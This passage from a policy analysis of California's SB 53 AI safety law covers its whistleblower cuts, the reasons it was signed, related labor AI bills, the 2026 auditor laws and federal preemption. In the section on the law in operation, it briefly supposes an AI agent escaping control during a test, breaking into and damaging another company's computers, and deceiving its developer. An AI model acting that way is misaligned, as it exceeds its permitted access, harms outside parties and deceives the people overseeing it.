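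The whistleblower cuts caused the clearest disagreement within the alliance. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers and supported SB 53, called the narrower protection "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted fairly broad and standard rules, but legislators had narrowed them to certain people in certain parts of an AI company. She told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed.

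Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the danger of insiders revealing their trade secrets. He argued that if too many people could use the protections, more might use them unfairly.

Gandhi's concern is reasonable, but the final rule leaves out people whom even a cautious law might protect. Contractors who test a model for dangerous abilities can know more about it than most of the developer's employees. Assembly staff noted that these contractors had lost their protection, and by then legislators had also removed the audits. Together, these cuts made the state more dependent on a few safety employees.

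The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the disclosure rules before anyone is hurt, if they have reasonable cause for their belief. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated one defect when it reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. Rosenberg's complaint that employees would need a "crystal ball" is fairer, because it can be hard to know in advance whether a problem could injure more than 50 people.

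The law still excludes most workers and most kinds of harm. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, safety groups lost the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Present-harm groups gave up far less, because neither bill contained much for them apart from CalCompute, which Wiener kept in both.

California's compromise gave the industry a weaker model to point to, which may have hurt campaigners outside the state. New York's Legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53. At one point she proposed replacing its entire text with language copied almost word for word from California's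 law. According to the same report, the sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025.

### What the alliance got in return

SB 53 turned voluntary promises into legal duties. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to write existing commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Transformer described the bill less generously, as requiring a few powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, though inconsistently.

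The legal requirement is still a gain, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Anthropic argued that without a requirement, competition might tempt developers to reduce their safety and disclosure programs. Most frontier developers other than Meta had also signed a European code of practice that required safety frameworks, but the code didn't require them to publish the full text. Published frameworks could also help people who sue AI companies, since a court could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care.

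Economic Security California Action claimed a larger victory. In Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), Teri Olle welcomed "an investment in the computing power" for public AI research. The release said that CalCompute would reduce the market dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But SB 53 provided no money for CalCompute, which Transformer described as uncontroversial but probably unfeasible.

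### Why Newsom signed SB 53 and not SB 1047

There are four main explanations for the different outcomes: a broader coalition, a weaker bill, the report from Newsom's working group, and Anthropic's support.

The votes offer little evidence that the broader coalition made the difference, although that explanation is the most flattering to the alliance. The Senate passed SB 53 without a no vote in May 2025, when no union was yet on its list of supporters. By September the list had more than tripled, but eight senators voted against the bill. The bill had gained its transparency rules between the two votes, so some senators evidently cared more about what it did than about who supported it.

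The Assembly vote is more ambiguous. SB 53 did better there than SB 1047, but it had both more supporters and fewer requirements.

It isn't clear that Newsom faced more pressure from the coalition in 2025, either. The actors and women's groups who had publicly asked him to sign SB 1047 in 2024 were much less visible in the campaign for SB 53. If famous allies and public appeals had been decisive, SB 1047 should have had the better chance of being signed.

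The explanation that Newsom signed SB 53 because it was weaker than SB 1047 fits more of the evidence. SB 53 had fewer than half as many registered opponents, and Transformer reported that companies were making most of their complaints in Wiener's office instead of in public. If Encode was right that the governor's office helped shape the amendments, Newsom had little reason to veto the amended bill.

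Anthropic's support came after those amendments and was partly a result of the weaker bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing rules could quickly become outdated. The endorsement probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, since a frontier developer was saying it could comply.

Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, told Transformer before Anthropic's endorsement that he was about 75 percent confident SB 53 would become law by the end of September. That was one person's guess, but it shows that an informed observer already thought Newsom would probably sign it. Anthropic had also told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed that bill.

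The working group's report gave Newsom the expert basis he had asked for in his veto message. Fei-Fei Li's role made it especially useful to him, because she had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the report was hard to dismiss as the work of Wiener's allies. Yet Transformer wrote that the recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability.

SB 53 didn't always follow the working group's report closely. Legislators removed independent evaluation from the bill, though the group had emphasized it, and kept thresholds based on a company's size, which the group had warned against. The report seems to have helped the bill more by protecting it politically than by shaping its provisions.

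Other circumstances had also changed. Pelosi and eight other House Democrats had opposed SB 1047. By 2025 Newsom was a possible presidential candidate, which could have made him more or less likely to sign SB 53. Transformer noted that signing might appeal to Democratic voters who distrusted AI companies. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry".

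Two bills can't show how much each explanation mattered, because all four predict the same result. The coalition had grown, the bill had become weaker, the report had appeared and Anthropic had become friendlier, all before Newsom signed. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Messages between Newsom's and Wiener's offices** might show whether Newsom made his signature depend on particular cuts.
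- **Dated drafts with the names of the people who proposed each change** would show whether Anthropic, other companies or the governor's office had the most influence.
- **Accounts from legislators who voted against SB 1047 but for SB 53** could show whether a union or consumer group changed their minds.
- **A strict bill with a broad coalition, or a weak one with few supporters,** would help separate the coalition's effect from the bill's content.

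New York comes close to providing a third case, but its governor and legislators also negotiated over the text under pressure from the industry.

Newsom probably signed SB 53 mainly because it was weaker than SB 1047, and the working group's report made it easier for him to accept a second bill. The alliance mattered most earlier, when its co-sponsors helped draft the bills and kept the campaign going after he vetoed SB 1047. There is little sign that the additional unions and consumer groups changed his decision.

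### SB 53 in operation

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the state's first summaries of safety incidents and employees' warnings aren't due until January 1, 2027. If the Attorney General sues a company, the case will normally be public, but a warning that leads to no lawsuit may remain secret.

Most large developers already shared their safety policies, so new frameworks on company websites aren't enough to show that the law is working. Stronger evidence would be companies disclosing risks they used to omit, or continuing to publish details they would otherwise have dropped.

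The late amendments could matter a great deal if a developer loses control of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) during a test, and the agent breaks into another company's computers and damages them but injures nobody. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident included a loss of control that damaged property. Under the final law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

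The developer might still have to report the breach if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the agent deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Most breaches would meet neither condition, even if they seriously harmed the victim.

The Attorney General could also act against a developer that broke its own framework, whether or not the breach was reportable. For example, the Attorney General could act against a company that had promised in its framework to isolate its agents during tests and then failed to do so, but it would be harder to punish a company that had made no such promise.

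Newsom's signature didn't fund CalCompute, the planned computing cluster, which needs a separate appropriation. The consortium's first task would be to report on what the cluster would cost to build and run. Under the July 2025 text described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the consortium would also recommend sources of funding and then dissolve. Even if legislators pay for the report, they will have to fund the computers separately.

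## Whether the partners supported each other on other AI laws

Safety groups gave unions and other groups focused on present harms little visible help with those groups' own AI bills. In 2025 four organizations sponsored California's two main bills on automated decisions, and three of them also supported SB 53. None of SB 53's three co-sponsors or the 14 safety groups listed as supporting it registered support for or opposition to SB 7, a labor bill on automated management. The best evidence that the two sides helped each other comes from a fight with the federal government over whether states could regulate AI at all.

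### The bills on present harms

Most of the bills dealt with automated decision systems. These programs produce a score, category or recommendation about a person, which an organization uses to assist or replace human judgment. A landlord might use one to screen tenants, and a delivery company to decide which drivers to drop.

| Bill | Main content | Author and outside sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
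| AB 2930 (2024) | Assess automated decision systems for discrimination | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Died in the Senate without a final vote |
| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Test the systems, tell people when one is judging them and explain the decision | Bauer-Kahan; SEIU California and TechEquity Action | Paused in September 2025; died in August 2026 |
| SB 7 (2025) | Human review when employers use a system to discipline or fire workers | Jerry McNerney; California Federation of Labor Unions and California Teamsters | Vetoed in October 2025 |
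| AB 412 (2025) | Let copyright owners find out whether a developer trained a model on their work | Bauer-Kahan; SAG-AFTRA, Concept Art Association and National Association of Voice Actors | Still in a Senate committee at the end of 2025 |
| SB 947 (2026) | A narrower version of SB 7 | McNerney; California Federation of Labor Unions | Signed in September 2026 |
| AB 1883 (2026) | Limits on AI surveillance at work | Isaac Bryan | Signed in September 2026 |
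| SB 951 (2026) | Disclosure when AI causes a mass layoff | Senator Reyes; California Federation of Labor Unions | Signed in September 2026 |

Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, had carried a similar bill, AB 331, in 2023. AB 2930 would have let people opt out of automated decisions and required companies to assess their systems. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* describes how legislators narrowed the bill in August 2024. The amended version covered only employment, leaving out housing, health care and financial services. It no longer applied to state and local agencies, and the Attorney General could no longer enforce it.

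Privacy advocates also criticized AB 2930. According to Consumer Watchdog, technology companies such as Workday, which sells software for managing employees, seemed to have helped write the first draft. The state's privacy agency hesitated to support the bill and wanted stronger rules on risk assessments and opting out. Legislators then moved AB 2930 to the Senate's inactive file, where it died.

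AB 1018 was broader than the amended AB 2930, covering housing, health care and criminal justice as well as jobs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) was one of 48 organizations that signed a letter supporting it. The Assembly passed it 50–16 in June 2025. In September Bauer-Kahan postponed it until the following year. The *1018 Legislative Update* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025) attributes the delay to more discussion with interested groups and talks with the governor's office.

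AB 1018 became active again in August 2026. The Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) describes the new amendments as a substantial narrowing. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the bill still missed the deadline for a Senate vote and is dead.

SB 7 got further. Its supporters argued that software was already managing and firing people. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 7*, they cited a national survey in which 40 percent of workers experienced some automated management of their tasks, including 63 percent of Black workers, 52 percent of Latino workers and 35 percent of white workers. EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), a later letter to Newsom, gave examples from gig work. Amazon's delivery drivers reported losing their jobs over traffic jams and locked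 apartment complexes, and nurses reported that apps had cut them off for missing a shift when they were sick.

Employers objected that SB 7 covered even simple scheduling software. They cited an estimate that the bill would cost California businesses more than $1 billion a year if even a fraction of employees used their rights to see their data or appeal a decision.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes him as objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a law.

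AB 412 came from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and two groups of artists. When Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, SAG-AFTRA (2025) explained that it would let copyright owners ask a developer about its training data and sue if it didn't answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists the bill as pending in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

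### The laws that labor won in 2026

SB 7 required a human to look at other evidence only if an employer relied primarily on software to discipline or fire someone. McNerney returned with SB 947, and its April 2026 version was stricter on this point. It would have required a manager to investigate whenever software helped with the decision at all, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026). The bill covered independent contractors and let workers sue.

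The law that Newsom signed on September 30 is much narrower. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the duty to corroborate a decision again depends on whether the employer relied primarily on the software. If the reviewer can't back up the software's output, the employer can't use it. The employer must notify the worker, who can ask for a description of the data the system used. Unlike SB 7, the law doesn't apply to hiring or promotion and doesn't require a notice before an employer starts using a system.

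ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that gig workers lost their protection during the negotiations, so the Amazon drivers whom the unions had used as an example won't benefit. The state labor commissioner, the Attorney General and local prosecutors will enforce the law from July 2027.

AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or to collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety tools. The April version of SB 951 required employers to give 90 days' notice before automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was smaller. The final law only adds information to the notices that employers already had to give before mass layoffs. If AI wholly or substantially caused the layoffs, the employer must identify the jobs it is automating and the type of technology.

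An earlier version of SB 951 applied only to layoffs caused entirely by AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) quotes the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as saying that New York had received more than 160 mass-layoff notices under a similar rule, and none of them listed AI as the only cause. The group used this example to argue that the bill was unworkable. Committee staff agreed that hardly any layoff would be caused entirely by AI, and the bill's author accepted an amendment extending it to layoffs caused "wholly or substantially" by AI.

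In their letter supporting SB 951, the labor federation and its allies wrote that AI posed "an existential threat to human workers, government revenue, and society". They meant the loss of jobs and of the tax revenue from them, since the letter doesn't mention weapons or machines escaping control. The word "existential" had also come up in the debate over SB 1047 two years earlier, when Zoe Lofgren criticized that bill for its focus on "existential risks".

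Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, counted four laws as victories for workers, and TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) quotes her calling them "first-in-the-nation bills". No safety group appears among the supporters of SB 947 in April or SB 951 in July, so labor probably didn't need safety groups' help to win.

### How many organizations backed both SB 53 and SB 7

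SB 7 is the best bill for checking whether the partners supported each other because the Assembly privacy committee heard it on the same day as SB 53, and committee staff listed all the supporters of each bill. SB 7 had 45 supporters, including 16 unions. Only SEIU California and TechEquity Action were on both lists that day. The labor federation, which co-sponsored SB 7, was listed as a supporter of SB 53 by September.

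| Lists compared | On both | Share of SB 53's supporters | Share of SB 7's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bills, July 16, 2025 | 2 | 2 of 38 (5%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| SB 53 in September, SB 7 in July | 3 | 3 of 54 (6%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| SB 53 in September, SB 7 letter to Newsom in October | 3 | 3 of 54 (6%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

The overlap is small whichever lists one compares. Because safety groups and AI companies had less reason to take a position on workplace rules, it rises to 12 percent if one counts only the 26 present-harm groups among SB 53's supporters.

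The figures may understate labor's support for SB 53, because some of the unions that signed separately for SB 7 may have relied on the federation to represent them on SB 53. No safety group had a similar umbrella organization on SB 7's list.

The next table shows the positions of some of the most active organizations. The SB 7 column combines the July list with the October letter.

| Organization | SB 53 | SB 7 | SB 947 (April 2026) | SB 951 (July 2026) |
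|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Co-sponsor | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsor | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsor | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Support | Co-sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
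| SEIU California | Support | Support | Not listed | Support |
| Iron Workers | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| UFCW | Not listed | Support | Not listed | Not listed |
| California Nurses Association | Not listed | Support | Not listed | Support |
| TechEquity | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support | Not listed | Support | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Not listed | Support | Support | Support |
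| Common Sense Media | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| University of California | Support | Not listed | Not listed | Oppose unless amended |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

Only four of SB 53's 54 supporters backed any of the three workplace bills: the labor federation, SEIU California, TechEquity and Oakland Privacy. TechEquity backed all three, registering its support for SB 951 under the name of its sister organization, TechEquity Collaborative.

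Help on these bills therefore went mostly one way. The federation, SEIU California and TechEquity Action all supported SB 53 while they were trying to pass SB 7 or AB 1018, the two main 2025 bills on automated decisions. SB 53's co-sponsors did not register support for SB 7 or sign the letter to Newsom, but they may have supported AB 1018. EPIC's *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025) lists SEIU California and TechEquity Action as its first two signatories, but it is unclear whether any safety group was among the other 46.

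Business groups were more consistent. Three of SB 53's nine opponents also opposed SB 7, as did eight of the 21 organizations that had registered opposition to SB 1047 in June 2024. A trade association that dislikes new regulation can use much the same arguments against a frontier AI bill and a workplace bill, while a union or a safety group needs different reasons to support each.

### Neutral or opposed

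No safety group registered opposition to SB 7, SB 947 or SB 951, so the groups absent from the lists were neutral, as far as the public record shows. A safety group that wrote no letter on SB 7 left the labor federation with one fewer ally but did not work against it.

The University of California, which stood to host CalCompute under SB 53, was the only supporter of that bill to register against any of the three workplace bills. It opposed SB 951 unless legislators amended it. SB 951 would have imposed duties on the university as a large employer, so the conflict was between an employer and unions.

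Safety groups could have had ordinary reasons to stay out of the unions' other AI bills. Encode had a very small staff. Many safety groups are charities, and federal tax law limits how much charities can lobby. A researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, can speak with authority about a model deceiving its developer but probably not about warehouse shift scheduling. The unions may also never have asked for help.

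These explanations are only partial, because signing a joint letter takes little time or expertise. The leaders of SB 53's campaign had the federation and SEIU California as allies. If mutual support had been part of the bargain, they could easily have shown it by signing the October letter, when SB 53 was already law.

The safety groups weren't unusual in being absent from SB 7's list. Of the 26 SB 53 supporters focused on present harms, 23 were also missing, including Common Sense Media and Economic Security California Action. The latter is the most surprising absence, since its main cause is ordinary people's economic welfare. Most of SB 53's supporters seem to have kept to their own subjects, such as children's media, privacy or extinction risk.

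Legislators supported each other more strongly than the organizations did. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). The next day Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1018, voted for SB 53 in the committee she chaired. Neither vote was a great sacrifice for a Democrat interested in technology, but the two did not treat each other as rivals even though their AI bills were competing.

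### Whether the frontier bills took attention from the others

According to the 2025 calendar, bills such as SB 7 and AB 1018 had no delayed hearings or missed votes until the last night of the session. They might have had such delays if SB 53 had been crowding them out, as the distraction argument implies.

| Stage in 2025 | SB 53 | SB 7 | AB 1018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First house passed the bill | May 28 | June 2 | June 2 |
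| Policy committee in the second house | July 16 | June 25 and July 16 | July 15 |
| Appropriations committee in the second house | August 29 | August 29 | August 29 |
| Second house passed the bill | September 12 | September 11 | No vote |
| Newsom's decision | Signed September 29 | Vetoed October 13 | None |

On July 16, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed SB 7 by 9–4, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7*, and SB 53 by 10–0. The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, voted for SB 53 and against SB 7. Isaac Bryan, who later wrote AB 1883, voted for SB 7 and did not vote on SB 53.

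SB 53 got one more hearing than usual because legislators had rewritten it on the Assembly floor, and the rules required it to return to the privacy committee on September 11. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records Bauer-Kahan limiting each side to two main witnesses with two minutes each, or eight minutes in all. The Assembly passed SB 7 the same day, so the extra hearing evidently didn't prevent a vote on that bill.

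Formal hearings are a poor measure of attention, though, because near the end of a session hearing time is probably less scarce than the time of the few people who negotiate the final text, especially the governor's staff. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape SB 53's last amendments, and Bauer-Kahan wanted more time to talk to the same office about AB 1018. Legislators amended both bills on September 5. The governor's staff might have reached an agreement on AB 1018 if they hadn't been working on SB 53, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

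Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1018, went on hold shortly after SB 7 passed on the night of September 12. LegiList's *AB 1018*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows that Wiener asked to move the bill to the inactive file. His request is weak evidence that he sacrificed her bill for his own. An Assembly bill needs a senator to handle it on the Senate floor, and Wiener was probably doing that for Bauer-Kahan, who announced the pause herself and called it a commitment to getting the law right.

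The reported causes of failure are about the bills themselves:

- Newsom considered SB 7 too broad and thought new privacy rules already covered part of the problem.
- AB 1018 still lacked the agreement its author wanted with the governor's office and other interested groups.
- Business groups campaigned against strict AI regulation throughout the last weeks of the 2025 session.

SB 7 also faced far more opponents than SB 53. About 50 organizations had registered against SB 7 by July 16, while SB 53 had six. SB 7's opponents included grocers, hospitals, winegrape growers, counties and more than a dozen local chambers of commerce. A rule on firing workers affects almost every employer in California, while SB 53 affected a few AI companies. This difference explains much of what happened to the two bills, even if neither bill hurt the other.

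The failure of two bills in the same session does not prove that one displaced the other, since they may have failed for a shared reason or for unrelated ones. In August 2024, legislators removed important provisions from SB 1047 and AB 2930 on the same day. If SB 1047 had been drawing support away from AB 2930, SB 1047 should have benefited. A shared cause, such as pressure from technology companies, fits this pattern better.

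Bills also often fail. Legislators referred 90 bills to the Assembly privacy committee in 2025, and 35 became law, so any bill that passed did so while many others failed. To show that SB 53 displaced AB 1018, one would need evidence that AB 1018 would have passed without SB 53, such as a legislator having dropped AB 1018 to save time for SB 53.

The 2026 session is a rough test of whether SB 53 had been an obstacle to other AI bills, because it was already law by then. AB 1018 failed again, which suggests that SB 53 hadn't been its main obstacle. SB 947 succeeded where SB 7 had failed, but only after McNerney and the other legislators had removed much of what employers disliked. The comparison is imperfect because legislators also passed two laws on AI auditing that year.

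Many bills on present harms passed alongside SB 53 in 2025, too. Newsom signed AB 621, which strengthened legal remedies against apps that make fake nudes, and AB 316, which stops a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. He also signed laws against algorithms that help companies fix prices and against chatbots that pose as licensed health workers.

A frontier bill did attract more than its share of attention in the press. In its August 2024 post on the amendments, Consumer Watchdog, a group concerned mainly with present harms, put SB 1047 first and gave it about twice as much space as AB 2930, the discrimination bill, which might have affected far more people. But publicity wasn't necessarily an advantage. It brought SB 1047 powerful enemies as well as celebrity supporters, and the less famous bills on deepfakes did better.

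The distraction argument therefore has some support as a description of news coverage but very little as an explanation for these bills' defeats. Survey experiments on public concern, such as those by Hoes and Gilardi, can't settle the question because they don't measure the possible loss of negotiators' time.

### The auditing laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by McNerney, and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan. The two laws set rules for independent auditors of AI systems. Legislators had removed provisions on such auditors from SB 53 a year earlier. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying the state can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework".

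The headline is misleading, because AB 1405 and SB 813 don't require any company to get an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that they regulate the auditors. Under AB 1405, anyone who checks whether an AI company's internal controls comply with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest could affect their judgment, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher status, with government credentials, for "independent verification organizations".

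A company that chooses to be audited may get some help in court if someone sues it over harm from its AI. That benefit could divide the groups that had worked together on SB 53. A safety group might accept some reduction in a company's legal risk in return for a competent outside check on a dangerous model, particularly since SB 53 no longer has an audit requirement. A consumer or civil-rights group might worry more about the person suing. For example, a woman who believes an employer's software rejected her because of her age could find her case harder to win if the software's maker can show the court a favorable audit.

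It isn't clear that the groups divided in this way. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names OpenAI as a supporter of both bills and the Business Software Alliance as an opponent. It doesn't mention any union, civil-society group or safety group on either side. The known disagreement is within the industry. The Alliance feared that California would create its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

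OpenAI's support is easier to understand because audits remain voluntary. A large developer can afford a good auditor and may gain some legal protection, while smaller software companies that sell to California employers may expect more paperwork. The laws could still be useful if legislators later require audits of frontier models, because the state will already have rules on who can do them.

Auditors under AB 1405 may be more useful at first to people concerned with present harms. SB 53 still doesn't require audits of models that could help make a biological weapon. Newsom also signed SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots for children, which does require independent safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). If those audits fall under AB 1405's definition, the auditors' first compulsory work will be checking whether chatbots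 are safe for teenagers.

On September 18 Newsom ordered state officials to speed up both laws by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies. He also asked a group of experts how California could strengthen its existing safety laws. The governor's own initiative may therefore give safety groups back some of what they lost in 2025.

### The defense of state laws against Washington

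The partners had a stronger reason to help each other when Congress threatened their laws at the same time. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the provision to pressure states through federal broadband money, but voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it.

The ban would have covered laws on catastrophic risk, fake nudes, biased hiring and children's chatbots, so the organizations and parents behind Encode's open letters against it didn't have to agree on which harm mattered most, only that states should keep the power to act. Opposing the ban also required less of a group than supporting a partner's bill, because a safety group that opposed it was protecting SB 53, which was then still in the Legislature, as well as any future law on automated firing.

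The near-unanimous vote makes it hard to measure the effect of these letters. Republican and Democratic state officials had also objected to the ban, and many senators had their own reasons to protect state laws on child safety or artists' rights. The episode is stronger evidence that the groups could cooperate than that their cooperation decided the vote.

President Trump pursued the same goal by executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass to override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 still took effect in January.

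The order treated some present harms differently from others. It criticized Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which EPIC had compared to AB 1018, but exempted child safety laws from its proposal that Congress override state laws. A proposal like this could split the coalition behind SB 53. Twelve of the bill's supporters in September 2025 worked mainly on children, youth or education, and they could keep the laws they cared about most while unions and safety groups lost theirs.

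By September 2026 both sides of the debate were asking for national rules, though they wanted different kinds. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditing laws. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do. Later that month AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that relied mainly on companies regulating themselves. It matters a great deal to California's groups whether a national law would add to state laws or replace them.

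Suppose Congress offered to make frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities and to let federal officials block a release. In exchange, states would lose the power to pass any AI laws. A safety group could reasonably prefer this to SB 53, which gives officials no power to block a release. The labor federation would lose SB 947 and get nothing for workers. Such an offer would test the alliance far more than the ten-year ban did, because the ban offered safety groups nothing in return.

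Among SB 53's supporters, Anthropic came closest to favoring federal rules over state ones. In its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it wrote that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". But it supported SB 53 because it didn't think California should wait for Congress, and the letter contains no offer to give up state laws on discrimination or workplace surveillance. There is no clear evidence that any union, civil-society group or nonprofit safety group behind SB 53 made such an offer either.

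SB 53 combines state and federal rules in a less damaging way. California's emergency services office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply by following the federal rule. They avoid reporting the same incident under two systems, and the rest of California's AI laws stay in force. Safety groups could support a national safety standard written this way without giving up their partners' laws.
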